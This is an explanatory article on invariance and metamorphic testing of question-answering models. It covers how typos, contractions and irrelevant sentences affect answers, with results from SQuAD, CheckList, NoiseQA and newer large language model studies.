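# Edits that should leave a question-answering model's answer unchanged: typos, contractions, name and location swaps, and irrelevant sentences

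## How an invariance test on a question-answering model works

A question-answering model takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. In reading comprehension, the model also receives a passage, and the answer must come from that passage. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, which is how often its answers to a few thousand questions match the ones people gave. An invariance test measures whether the model's answer stays the same after a small automatic edit, also called a "perturbation", that should not affect it. The edit might swap two letters in the question or passage, change "what is" to "what's", or add an unrelated sentence to the passage. The tester compares the model's answers before and after the edit and counts any difference as a failure.

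A person who has read that rain falls because of gravity will still answer "gravity" when the question contains a typo. A model that switches to another answer was probably relying on something other than the content of the passage. Its accuracy on clean questions will then overstate its accuracy in use, because users make typos. The tester also needs no answer key, because the test compares two answers from the same model.

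### Passages, questions and answer spans

Many of these tests are designed for the task format set by the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the more prominent pages of English Wikipedia, split them into paragraphs, and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, each answered by a span, which is an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to find the right clause and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

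The workers had instructions to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. When Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand, every one differed from its answer sentence in vocabulary or grammar, and in a third of them a synonym linked the question to the sentence. A model therefore has to connect the question's wording with different wording in the passage, and a small edit can disrupt that connection.

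SQuAD comes with two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer. F1 is more lenient and measures word overlap. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The F1 for one answer is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and R (recall) is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the model's answer.

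Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Without the article "the", the reference has four words. Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision (P) is 1, and they are two of its four words, so recall (R) is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while the exact match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. The F1 for the whole dataset is the average over its questions.

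The monsoon phrases come from a real disagreement between two crowdworkers. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for each question in the development and test sets, and scored one person's answer against the others'. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. In most of the mismatches, as in the monsoon example, one worker included a few inessential words that another left out.

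### Checking an answer without knowing it

Exact match and F1 both require someone to have written down the right answer beforehand. Software engineers faced the same requirement long before language models existed. They normally check a program by comparing its output with the correct output, and they call whatever supplies the correct output (a table, a second program, a person) a test oracle. Often no oracle exists. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it is hard to check whether the route is the shortest. But if every connection runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know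 the true distance to find it.

In their example, a program with one faulty line reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, by way of d and b. The number looks plausible. Running the program on the reverse journey, and on the two parts of the journey separately (c to b, then b to a), exposes the fault.

In 1998, Chen and colleagues proposed building new test cases mainly from tests that a program had apparently passed, which testers tended to set aside as uninformative. The proposal assumes that the program may still contain errors, however good its last output looked. An invariance test similarly builds new cases from a SQuAD question that the model answered correctly. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that swapping the ends of a path is useless as a test when some connections in the network run only one way, since the distances in the two directions may really differ. Anyone can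 look up whether a network has one-way connections, but the problem is much harder in language because whether two English texts call for the same answer is sometimes a matter of judgement.

An invariance test still saves a lot of labour. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) uses squaring as an example. The squares of 3 and −3 must be equal, whatever their value, so an engineer can write this rule down once and use it to check any number of automatically generated pairs without labelled answers.

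The general definition is short. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

For an invariance test, n is usually 2. The function f is the model, x₁ is the original question with its passage (the "source input"), and x₂ is the edited version (the "follow-up input"). The input relation holds when x₂ differs from x₁ only by an edit that should not change the answer. The output relation is equality, f(x₁) = f(x₂). The tester reports a fault when the input relation holds but the output relation does not.

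The input to a large language model consists of a text and an instruction that describes the task. Cho and colleagues edit only the text. If the instruction changed too, nobody could tell which edit had changed the answer.

A test can't require equal answers after every edit, because some edits should change the answer. Suppose an edit changes Chicago to Los Angeles in the passage "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York". The answer to "Where did Paul travel to?" should stay the same, but the answer to "Where did Paul travel from?" should become Los Angeles, which the tester has to work out from the edit. When the answer should change with the edit, the edit is called answer-tracking, or "equivariant" in the papers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a wider definition that covers these edits, because it allows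 a relation to involve inputs and outputs together.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a general black-box procedure for testing language models. The tester needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its training data or details of its structure, so the procedure works equally well on a commercial system behind a paid interface.

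A tester who uses CheckList fills in a matrix. Each row is a capability the model should have. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and the like), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (knowing whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and logic. Each column is one of three types of test.

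| Type of test | What the tester expects | An example from CheckList |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | The right answer, which the tester has supplied | Passage: "Mary is smarter than John." Question: "Who is the smartest kid?" Answer: "Mary" |
| Invariance test | The same output after an edit | In a tweet to an airline, "Cuba" becomes "Canada"; the model's judgement of the tweet's mood should stay as it was |
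| Directional expectation test | A change in a known direction | "You are lame." joins the end of a tweet; the judgement should not become more favourable |

Only the minimum functionality test needs a known correct answer for each case. The other two derive from metamorphic testing and run on unlabelled text. Some cells of the matrix have no sensible test, and the same model can get very different results across the others. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example matrix, Google's commercial sentiment analysis service failed 76.4% of the minimum functionality tests for negation and 20.8% of the invariance tests that changed a place name.

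Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) use toy sentences to show how a test runs in *CheckList*, the documentation for the code they released with their paper. The tester starts with "John is a man", "Mary is a woman" and "John is an apostle". For each sentence containing "John", an edit function produces one copy with "Luke" instead and another with "Mark". It returns nothing for the sentence about Mary, so that sentence is dropped. This leaves two groups of three sentences, each made up of an original and two edited versions, and the model processes all six.

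An expectation function then compares the model's output for each edited sentence with its output for the original. It returns a positive number for a pass, zero or a negative number for a failure, and a blank if the test does not apply. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, excluding blanks. For reading comprehension, each example pairs a passage with a question. The edit function changes one and copies the other, and the expectation function compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

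The failure rate depends partly on how many edited versions of a question are grouped into one case. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) formally defines CheckList's invariance tests so that a case passes only if the answers to all its edited versions agree with the answer to the original. A case with more versions therefore has more chances to fail. If each edited version had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a case with one version would fail 5% of the time and a case with five versions about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Two failure rates are comparable only if their cases have similar numbers of versions.

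Testers must also decide how large a change counts as a failure. In their sentiment tests, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded a failure only when the model's predicted label changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1, so small shifts between two almost equally likely labels did not count. The SQuAD answers they released don't include probabilities, so anyone who reruns that suite can compare only the wording.

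Their SQuAD example uses a passage about Thomas Newcomen's early steam engines and the engines' "duty", an old measure of the work an engine did for a given quantity of coal. According to the passage, Newcomen's designs had "a duty of about 7 million", though "most were closer to 5 million". The question is "What was the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine?", and the model, a version of Google's BERT-large trained on SQuAD, answers "7 million". The edit function then swaps two adjacent letters in the question, changing "duty" to "udty", and leaves the passage unchanged. BERT-large now answers "5 million", so the case fails.

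A human reader would hardly notice the misspelling and would have no reason to switch from one figure to the other. Both figures are the right kind of number and appear a few words apart in the same sentence, so a model has to use the meaning of the question to choose between them. The misspelling may have kept the model from connecting "duty" in the question with "duty" in the passage, but one pair of answers is not enough to confirm this.

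The example also shows a weakness of F1 for comparing two answers. "7 million" and "5 million" share one word of two, so their F1 is 0.5, while "Monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" score 0.67. A change that turns the answer into a different number therefore scores only a little worse than one that adds some harmless words. Requiring identical wording is too strict, because it counts the harmless change as a failure too. Anyone testing a model that answers in free text has to choose a standard between these two, and the failure rate depends on that choice.

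BERT-large changed its answer in 11.6% of the test cases that swapped two neighbouring letters in the question, and in 9.8% of those that added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. Ribeiro and colleagues print no example of the second test. Yet the same model had an F1 of 93.2 on the ordinary SQuAD questions, above the human score that Rajpurkar's team had measured four years earlier, so by the usual measure the task looked more or less finished.

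These results are from 2020, for one model of that time, and are no guide to the language models of 2026. They also don't show that typos do more damage than irrelevant sentences. Luz de Araujo and Roth count about 2,000 invariance cases in the entire released suite for SQuAD. If each rate were based on 500 cases, for instance, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, and the observed difference is 1.8 points.

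The two rates are also hard to compare with those for other tasks. The same letter swap changed 5.2% of a smaller BERT model's predictions about the sentiment of tweets, and 18.2% of its predictions about whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. The sentiment test was more lenient because of its 0.1 threshold. Sentiment also has only a few possible labels, whereas a SQuAD answer can change to any other span in the passage.

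Neither the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues nor their software's documentation reports how often BERT-large changed its SQuAD answers after edits to contractions, names or locations. The software includes all three as ready-made edits, but the paper prints only a selection of tests, and the only invariance tests it prints for SQuAD are the letter swap and the added sentence. The documentation gives the commands for running the SQuAD suite on stored BERT answers, but not the failure rates for these three edits.

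The paper has one relevant result about names, though it comes from a functionality test. The passages follow the pattern "John is not a doctor, Mary is", and the question is "Who is a doctor?" When the man's name came first, BERT-large wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman's name came first, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. The bias reversed for "secretary", where the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. Since the grammar of the passages is the same throughout, changing the names could change the model's answers, at least when the names suggest a sex and the question is about an occupation.

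### Consistent and wrong

An invariance test doesn't compare the model's answers with the correct one, so a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. If BERT-large had answered "5 million" both before and after the typing error, it would have passed that case. A model that always returns the first word of the passage would pass every test that swaps letters in the question.

Luz de Araujo and Roth took a BERT-large that already performed well on SQuAD and trained it further on part of the CheckList suite, to see whether training on such tests improves a model. For the invariance cases, the training rewarded the model for making the same prediction before and after the edit. Some of the resulting models did this by returning the first word, a full stop or nothing at all, both on the invariance tests and on ordinary SQuAD questions. The same models scored almost perfectly on the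 functionality tests, for which the training had supplied right answers.

After the simplest version of this training, exact match on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Luz de Araujo and Roth report a harmonic mean of 7.33 between that 3.82% and the average pass rate on the suite, which implies a pass rate of roughly 90%. The same calculation gives about 56% for the model before the extra training, so the suite alone would have shown a large improvement.

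A simple remedy was to mix ordinary SQuAD questions with the tests during the extra training, after which exact match fell only to 83.41%. Testers therefore need an accuracy figure alongside the failure rate. A low failure rate is good news if the model answers most questions correctly, but it is hard to interpret if nobody has measured the model's accuracy.

A failure gives more information than a pass. If the edit preserved the meaning and the question has only one right answer, at least one of two different answers must be wrong, but the test does not show which. Cho and colleagues found an example in GPT-4, which had to decide whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4 chose "neither" for the original and "follows" for a paraphrase of it. The conflict proved that GPT-4 had made a mistake, but someone had to read the text to learn that "neither"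 was correct. The text gave no evidence that the man in it was performing, since he might have been playing at home.

In the Newcomen engine example, the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. A model can also fail the test by answering wrongly before the edit and correctly after it, or by giving two different wrong answers. All three count equally towards the failure rate, so an 11.6% failure rate does not mean that accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

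A test can fail even when the model has made no error. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, covering several language tasks, and found an average failure rate of 18%. When they examined 937 of the failures by hand, only around 60% were real errors. They attribute most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on language, where an automatic edit does not always preserve what it should, and found nothing in them specific to large language models. Comparing answers with human labels exposed more faults overall, but labels are expensive and the metamorphic tests caught failures that the labelled tests had missed, so it is better to use both methods.

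### Oversensitivity and overstability

An invariance test checks for oversensitivity, which occurs when a model changes its answer although the meaning has not changed. A clear example is a model changing its answer when a typo turns "duty" into "udty".

The opposite fault is overstability, in which the model treats two texts as the same although their meanings differ. CheckList's tests on Quora questions included pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" The smaller BERT model wrongly labeled such pairs as duplicates 98.0% of the time, while RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, did so 34.4% of the time.

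An invariance test cannot detect this overstability. A model that ignored "before" and "after" would score no worse on a test that expects its answers to stay the same, and it might score better, since a typo in a word the model ignores cannot change its answer. The models that returned the first word of the passage had an excellent pass rate even though they were extremely overstable.

To catch overstability, the tester has to make edits that should change the answer. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, including several for question answering. One swaps "before" and "after", and another inserts a negation into a yes-or-no question. In both cases, the model fails if its answer stays the same.

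## Typing errors in the question or the passage

People often misspell questions and other people still answer them, so a typo is the easiest edit to defend in an invariance test. CheckList imitated typing errors by swapping letters, which changed 11.6% of BERT-large's answers. Testers also replace letters with those on nearby keys, drop or double letters, and copy misspellings from real writers, and they may alter one word in a text or most of them. A failure rate for typos is hard to interpret unless the report states which kinds of error were introduced and how many words they affected.

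### Ways of making a typo

The table applies six methods to an invented question, "When did the Newcomen engine become available?" Each method edits only the last word.

| Method | Edited question |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | When did the Newcomen engine become avialable? |
| Replace a letter with a nearby key | When did the Newcomen engine become avaulable? |
| Drop a letter | When did the Newcomen engine become avalable? |
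| Double a letter | When did the Newcomen engine become availlable? |
| Add a nearby key | When did the Newcomen engine become availkable? |
| Insert a common misspelling | When did the Newcomen engine become availible? |

The last misspelling comes from Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, which documents the edits in HELM, a suite of tests for language models. HELM looks up each word in a list of common misspellings and, if the word is listed, misspells it with a probability that the tester sets. A question with no listed words stays unchanged.

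Default settings for generating typos vary widely. In WildNLP, a toolkit from 2019, the nearby-key function edits 1% of the words (and at least one), the letter-dropping function edits half of them, and the swap function may edit all of them, according to the toolkit's documentation, *Aspects*. The swap function can also exchange two identical letters, such as the two t's in "letter", which leaves the word unchanged. Such cases count as passes unless the tester removes them. TextFlint, another testing toolkit, leaves the first and last letters of each word alone by default and accepts a list of words to skip.

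Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make automatic typos more like human ones. Their program, MulTypo, picks long words more often than short ones, in proportion to the square root of their length. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. It could turn "duty" into "udty", because d belongs to the left hand and u to the right, but it would never swap the e and the a in "ideal", because both belong to the left. It skips numbers, whether written as digits or words. On average, English-speaking participants judged 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a program that made the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard.

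The most realistic method of producing typing errors is to have people type. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) asked three people to retype 1,190 SQuAD questions. The typists could see the question but not what they typed, so they could not correct their mistakes. About half of the questions came out different. "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" The team also used a program that replaced letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, damaging each word with a probability of 25%. It turned the same question into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

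Real writing contains fewer errors than many of these tests. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) measured error rates in collections of corrected English writing. Errors, including grammatical mistakes, affected 4.7% of words written by native-speaking students and between 6.6% and 11.7% of words written by English learners. Zhao and colleagues put typos in 10%, 40% and 70% of the words, so only their lowest setting resembles ordinary writing.

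### Broken tokens

Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token. A misspelled word is usually missing from the vocabulary, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter tokens that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. One misplaced letter may therefore give the model a quite different set of tokens, even if a reader still recognizes the word.

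*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Typos made by hitting nearby keys lengthened one prompt from 48 tokens to 63. The fragments of the misspelled words received 67% of the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem.

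In reading comprehension, a typo in the question can make it harder for the model to match the question to the passage. If "duty" is misspelled as "udty", the question no longer contains a token that matches "duty" in the passage. Ravichander and colleagues found that misspelling every noun and adjective in the questions lowered BERT's F1 by 11.7 points, while misspelling every conjunction, pronoun and article lowered it by 6.7. This result fits the explanation, since nouns and adjectives are more likely to have a useful match in the passage.

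Broken tokens probably explain only part of the harm from typos. BiDAF, an older model that also processes words letter by letter, lost about as much F1 to typos as BERT did. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of broken tokens and longer prompts by padding clean GSM8K problems with neutral words. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved 66.2% of the padded problems, 64.2% of the problems with nearby-key typos, and 68.2% of the problems with letter swaps, so the swaps did less harm than the padding. In the main experiment, swaps at the same rate had cut the same model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%, which makes the controlled comparison hard to rely on.

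A regression over 4,160 answers gives more convincing evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that prompts with more broken tokens produced more wrong answers, even after controlling for length. They also imitated the errors of text-scanning software, which confuses characters that look alike. These errors broke words into more pieces than letter swaps did, but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy only slightly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that splitting words lowers accuracy mainly when the pieces are unfamiliar to the model.

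### Question, passage and answer span

The effect of a typo also depends on whether it is in the question or the passage. Ravichander and colleagues edited only the questions, since users type those, while the passages come from a source such as Wikipedia. A typo in the question damages the model's only description of what to look for.

Most words in a passage have little to do with any one question, so typos in them should matter less. Zhu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems to which earlier researchers had added an irrelevant sentence. Letter swaps in the relevant text lowered four models' accuracy by 21.0 points on average. The same amount of damage to the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Scattering ten typos over a long passage will probably cause fewer failures than putting all ten near the answer.

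A typo inside the answer span can cause a correct answer to be scored as wrong. If the passage is changed to say that rain "falls under gravtiy", a SQuAD model that picks the right span returns "gravtiy". Exact match and F1 against "gravity" are then both 0, and an invariance test that compares the wording records a failure. A longer answer can still get partial F1 credit. For example, "7 millino" has an F1 of 0.5 against "7 million".

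The tester can avoid this by leaving the answer span alone, or by comparing the positions of the two spans instead of their letters. When Náplava and colleagues tested BERT on a later version of SQuAD, they allowed only errors in accents, capital letters, spelling, and the beginnings and endings of words inside the answer, all of which keep the number of words the same. A model can still lose F1 for copying a misspelled answer, unless the reference answer receives the same typo. A large language model that writes its own answer may correct the spelling.

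### Typos that make another word, name or number

Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "from" into "form" and "causal" into "casual". Both results are ordinary words, so the tokenizer does not break them up and a simple spelling checker does not flag them. A reader can still answer "Where did Paul travel form?", because "form" makes no sense there and is easy to recognise as a typo. "Was the link casual?" makes sense but has a different meaning, so a model that answers it literally has not made a mistake.

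Checking each edited word against a dictionary removes most of these cases, but some testers include them on purpose. Náplava and colleagues' program turns "break" into "brake", and WildNLP has a setting that swaps in words that sound the same. Zhu and colleagues tried sound-alike words on Llama-3.3-70B, using GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Accuracy rose or fell by at most three points. This also fits the tokenization explanation, because the substitutes did not split any words. However, the test used only 100 questions.

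Typos in numbers are worse because they usually produce another valid number. Swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, and a reader cannot recover the 16 unless it appears elsewhere. In Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K tests, letter swaps turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when they changed a number and 33% of the time when they did not. Zhu and colleagues count all of these as failures, but a model that calculates correctly with 61 has answered the question it received. The edit is invalid because it changed the correct answer, so part of the measured loss on GSM8K comes from the test itself. Zhao and colleagues left numbers unedited for this reason.

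Readers can often tell which name a misspelling stands for. If the passage mentions nobody with a similar name, "Newcmoen" can only mean Newcomen. But dropping the t from "Martin" gives "Marin", and if the passage mentions both a Martin and a Marin, the typo changes who the question is about.

### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2019), in *Models in the Wild*, introduced WildNLP and used it to compare models on four tasks, including question answering. Newer models, which represent a word differently depending on its context, generally handled corrupted text better than models with one fixed representation per word. High accuracy on clean text did not guarantee that a model could handle corrupted text.

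NoiseQA compared the effect of typing errors with that of errors from other interfaces. Ravichander and colleagues recorded people reading the questions aloud and transcribed the recordings with Google's speech recognizer. They also used Google's software to translate professional German translations of the questions back into English. They left the passages unchanged. The table gives the F1 scores of three of the four models.

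| Questions | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Retyped by people | 68.3 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Nearby-key typos, 25% chance per word | 57.8 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Translated from German | 66.9 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| Spoken and transcribed | 57.6 | 67.1 | 73.6 |

Errors from real typing did the least harm, and errors from speech recognition did the most. Speech recognizers can lose names or turn a question into nonsense, and they usually leave out punctuation. Removing just the punctuation from clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points.

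Automatic typos lowered scores by 11.1 points on average across the four models, and human typos by 2.4. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this difference to quantity, since the program damaged about 25% of the words and the typists about 9%. Quantity explains most of the difference but perhaps not all of it, because automatic typos lowered scores by about 0.44 points for each per cent of words damaged, and human typos by about 0.27. The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of typo, so automatic typos were still useful for choosing between them. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on clean questions, and only the damaged ones showed that RoBERTa was more robust.

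### Large language models

Much larger models still lose accuracy to typos. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, typos in 10% of the words lowered the Qwen models' accuracy from just over 50% to around 45%, averaged over languages. The drop was smaller in English. Across all the English tasks, the same rate of typos lowered the average score of the Qwen models from 62.3 to 58.8 and that of the OLMo models from 57.5 to 55.8, while that of the Gemma models rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5.

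Larger models generally handle typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a test with typos in 1 to 16 tokens, in which the larger models kept more of their accuracy but still lost some. The test used only questions that each model had answered correctly without typos, so any changed answer became a wrong one, and the drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that changed.

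Most of the other studies report accuracy on all questions, where wrong answers that become right partly offset right answers that become wrong. A drop of eight points therefore means that at least 8% of the answers changed, and possibly many more.

The effect of typos may also depend on how difficult the questions are. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell steadily as the typo rate rose, but there was no clear trend on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *LANTERN* suggests that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the effect of the typos. Another possibility is that the small models tested answered few GPQA questions correctly even without typos, so their accuracy had little room to fall. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typos in legal multiple-choice questions affected some models much more than others, perhaps enough to change their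 ranking.

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reading comprehension, because they tested models on BoolQ, which includes a passage with each question. They altered 10% of the words, each at one letter position. Their results do not separate typos in the question from typos in the passage.

| Model | Clean accuracy on BoolQ | Nearby-key typos | Letter swaps | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
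| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 1,000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.5% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 1,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 1,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 89% | 89% | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 82% | 85% | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 88% | 77% | 87% | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 89% | 70% | 86% | 100 |

The accuracy losses of the four small models are well established, since Zhu and colleagues repeated each test with three random samples and the results varied little. The losses of the larger models are less certain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, because nearby-key typos lowered its accuracy by 19 points with reasoning and 11 without. But each accuracy figure comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of three to five points. Averaged over BoolQ and three other question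 sets, the losses were 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. These averages are better evidence, but they still come from only 400 questions.

Two of their other results suggest the opposite. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step before answering BoolQ questions, nearby-key typos lowered its score by three points instead of eight. Typos did not lower the score of Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, on its 100 questions. It would be odd if GPT-5.4 were so much worse than Llama-3.3-70B at reading misspelled passages, so these results need repeating on larger samples before anyone concludes that reasoning helps or hurts.

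### Spelling correction and training on noisy text

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before the model receives the text. In NoiseQA, a spelling checker raised BERT's F1 on the retyped questions by 1.4 points, about half of the 2.8 points lost to the typos.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried using the passage to correct typos in the question. If a noun or adjective in the question did not occur in the passage, their program treated it as a possible typo and replaced it with the most similar word in the passage, provided one was close enough. This recovered 0.8 points. The method can correct "udty" because "duty" is in the passage, but it can also replace correct words, since SQuAD's questions often use words that the passage lacks.

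Training on noisy text did no better. Ravichander and colleagues retrained BERT on about 90,000 SQuAD questions and copies with errors added. F1 on the retyped questions rose from 81.8 to 82.4, while F1 on clean questions fell from 84.7 to 83.9. F1 on spoken questions rose much more, from 67.1 to 75.9. Training on speech-recognition errors helped with typos more than training on typos did. Náplava and colleagues compared error correction with noisy training on other tasks. They found that correction worked better when training data was scarce, as in recognizing names, and noisy training worked better for translation, which had plenty of training data.

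Zhu and colleagues tested several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to nearby-key typos on BoolQ, but it slightly lowered accuracy on letter swaps, which it sometimes changed into the wrong word. These percentages are imprecise because each test had only 100 questions. The nearby-key typos had lowered accuracy by ten points, so the 30% recovery amounts to three questions. Warning the model that the text might contain typos lowered accuracy in every condition.

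Asking the model to rewrite the text before answering cut its accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to rewrites that altered facts in the passage. But guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model probably also often failed to give a usable yes or no. When the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting, accuracy on BoolQ questions with nearby-key typos returned to its typo-free level, but accuracy did not improve for letter swaps or on GSM8K.

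Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looked for rare and broken tokens. It was fairly good at finding damaged words, but it restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time and did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the four models. A wrong correction can be worse than the typo because the new word is spelled correctly, so nothing marks it as an error. They suggest that future models learn to handle damaged words during training, or process text as characters or bytes, but they did not test either approach.

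## Contractions and other small changes of wording

Unlike a typo, a contraction such as "what's" for "what is" is correct English, and it keeps the same meaning. Readers who can answer a question with one form can almost always answer it with the other, so a contraction is about the mildest edit an invariance test can make. Automating the edit is harder than it looks, though, and testers have seldom measured its effect separately from that of other edits.

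### Looking up word pairs

A program contracts text with a lookup table that pairs each full form ("what is") with its short form ("what's"). TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking and testing language models, builds this table by reversing a table of expansions. Its contraction function checks each pair of neighbouring words and replaces any pair in the table with the short form, so "I am 12 years old" becomes "I'm 12 years old". Expansion uses the table in the other direction, turning "isn't" into "is not".

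How a tool matches phrases affects which questions it changes. TextAttack's matching is case-sensitive, so it contracts "What is" at the start of a question only if its table has an entry with a capital W. The Python library niacin, which adds variation to text, ignores case but doesn't check where words begin and end. If its table contains "he is", it can turn "the island" into "the'sland".

TextFlint expands existing contractions and creates new ones in a single pass. In its example, "we're" becomes "we are" while "you are" becomes "you're". If the model's answer changes, the tester can't tell which edit caused it. HELM avoids this problem by having a separate function for each direction.

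### Where the table goes wrong

The table below shows what a simple lookup can do to some invented phrases.

| Original | After the lookup | Correct edit |
|---|---|---|
| What's been the result? | What is been the result? | What has been the result? |
| John's house | John is house | None, because "'s" marks possession |
| They'd go | They had go | They would go |
| Isn't it an engine? | Is not it an engine? | Is it not an engine? |
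| Do you know what it is? | Do you know what it's? | None, because "it is" can't contract here |

Expanding contractions causes most of the problems, because one contraction can have several full forms. An example supplied with a package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, shows its ordinary mode expanding "I'd like to know how I'd done that!" to "I had like to know how I had done that!" A more precise mode corrects the first "had" to "would".

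The word after "'d" often shows whether it means "had" or "would". A notebook on Observable (2022) tests a language parser on "They'd seen" (they had seen) and "They'd go" (they would go). But "They'd put coal in the boiler" could mean either, and only the surrounding text can show which. Shortening "had put" or "would put" to "'d put" creates this ambiguity. niacin contracts such phrases anyway and treats the meaning as preserved.

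Expanding the contraction in a negative question also changes the word order. "Isn't the Newcomen engine older?" normally becomes "Is the Newcomen engine not older?", with "not" after the subject, so the program has to find where the subject ends, which a lookup table can't do.

Expanding a contraction may change how people understand a negative question, even when the result is grammatical. "Isn't it probable that he'll come?" invites the answer "yes". "Is it not probable that he'll come?" may do the same, or it may ask whether his coming is improbable. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) encountered this ambiguity in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that they considered identical in meaning but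 that worded the negation differently, for example as "incorrect" or "not correct".

The ambiguity may explain part of that gap. Suppose the text says that Savir will probably be at the party, and the question is "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" Someone who takes this as a request for agreement will answer "yes", but the benchmark's logical reading requires "no". A contraction test is easier to interpret if it leaves out negative questions, or if people check them first.

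### What a correct contraction still changes

"What's the NASUWT?" and "What is the NASUWT?" are the same question, with the same words in the same order. A synonym is rarely so close to the word it replaces. The two forms differ mostly in tone. "What's" is less formal, and a person can insist on a disputed point by saying "it is a pump" but not by saying "it's a pump".

For a question-answering test, these differences don't matter unless they affect the answer. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, reports a reading group's objection that nobody has a precise, objective definition of meaning for establishing that two sentences are equivalent. But an invariance test only needs the two sentences to have the same effect in a particular task, which they can have without being synonyms.

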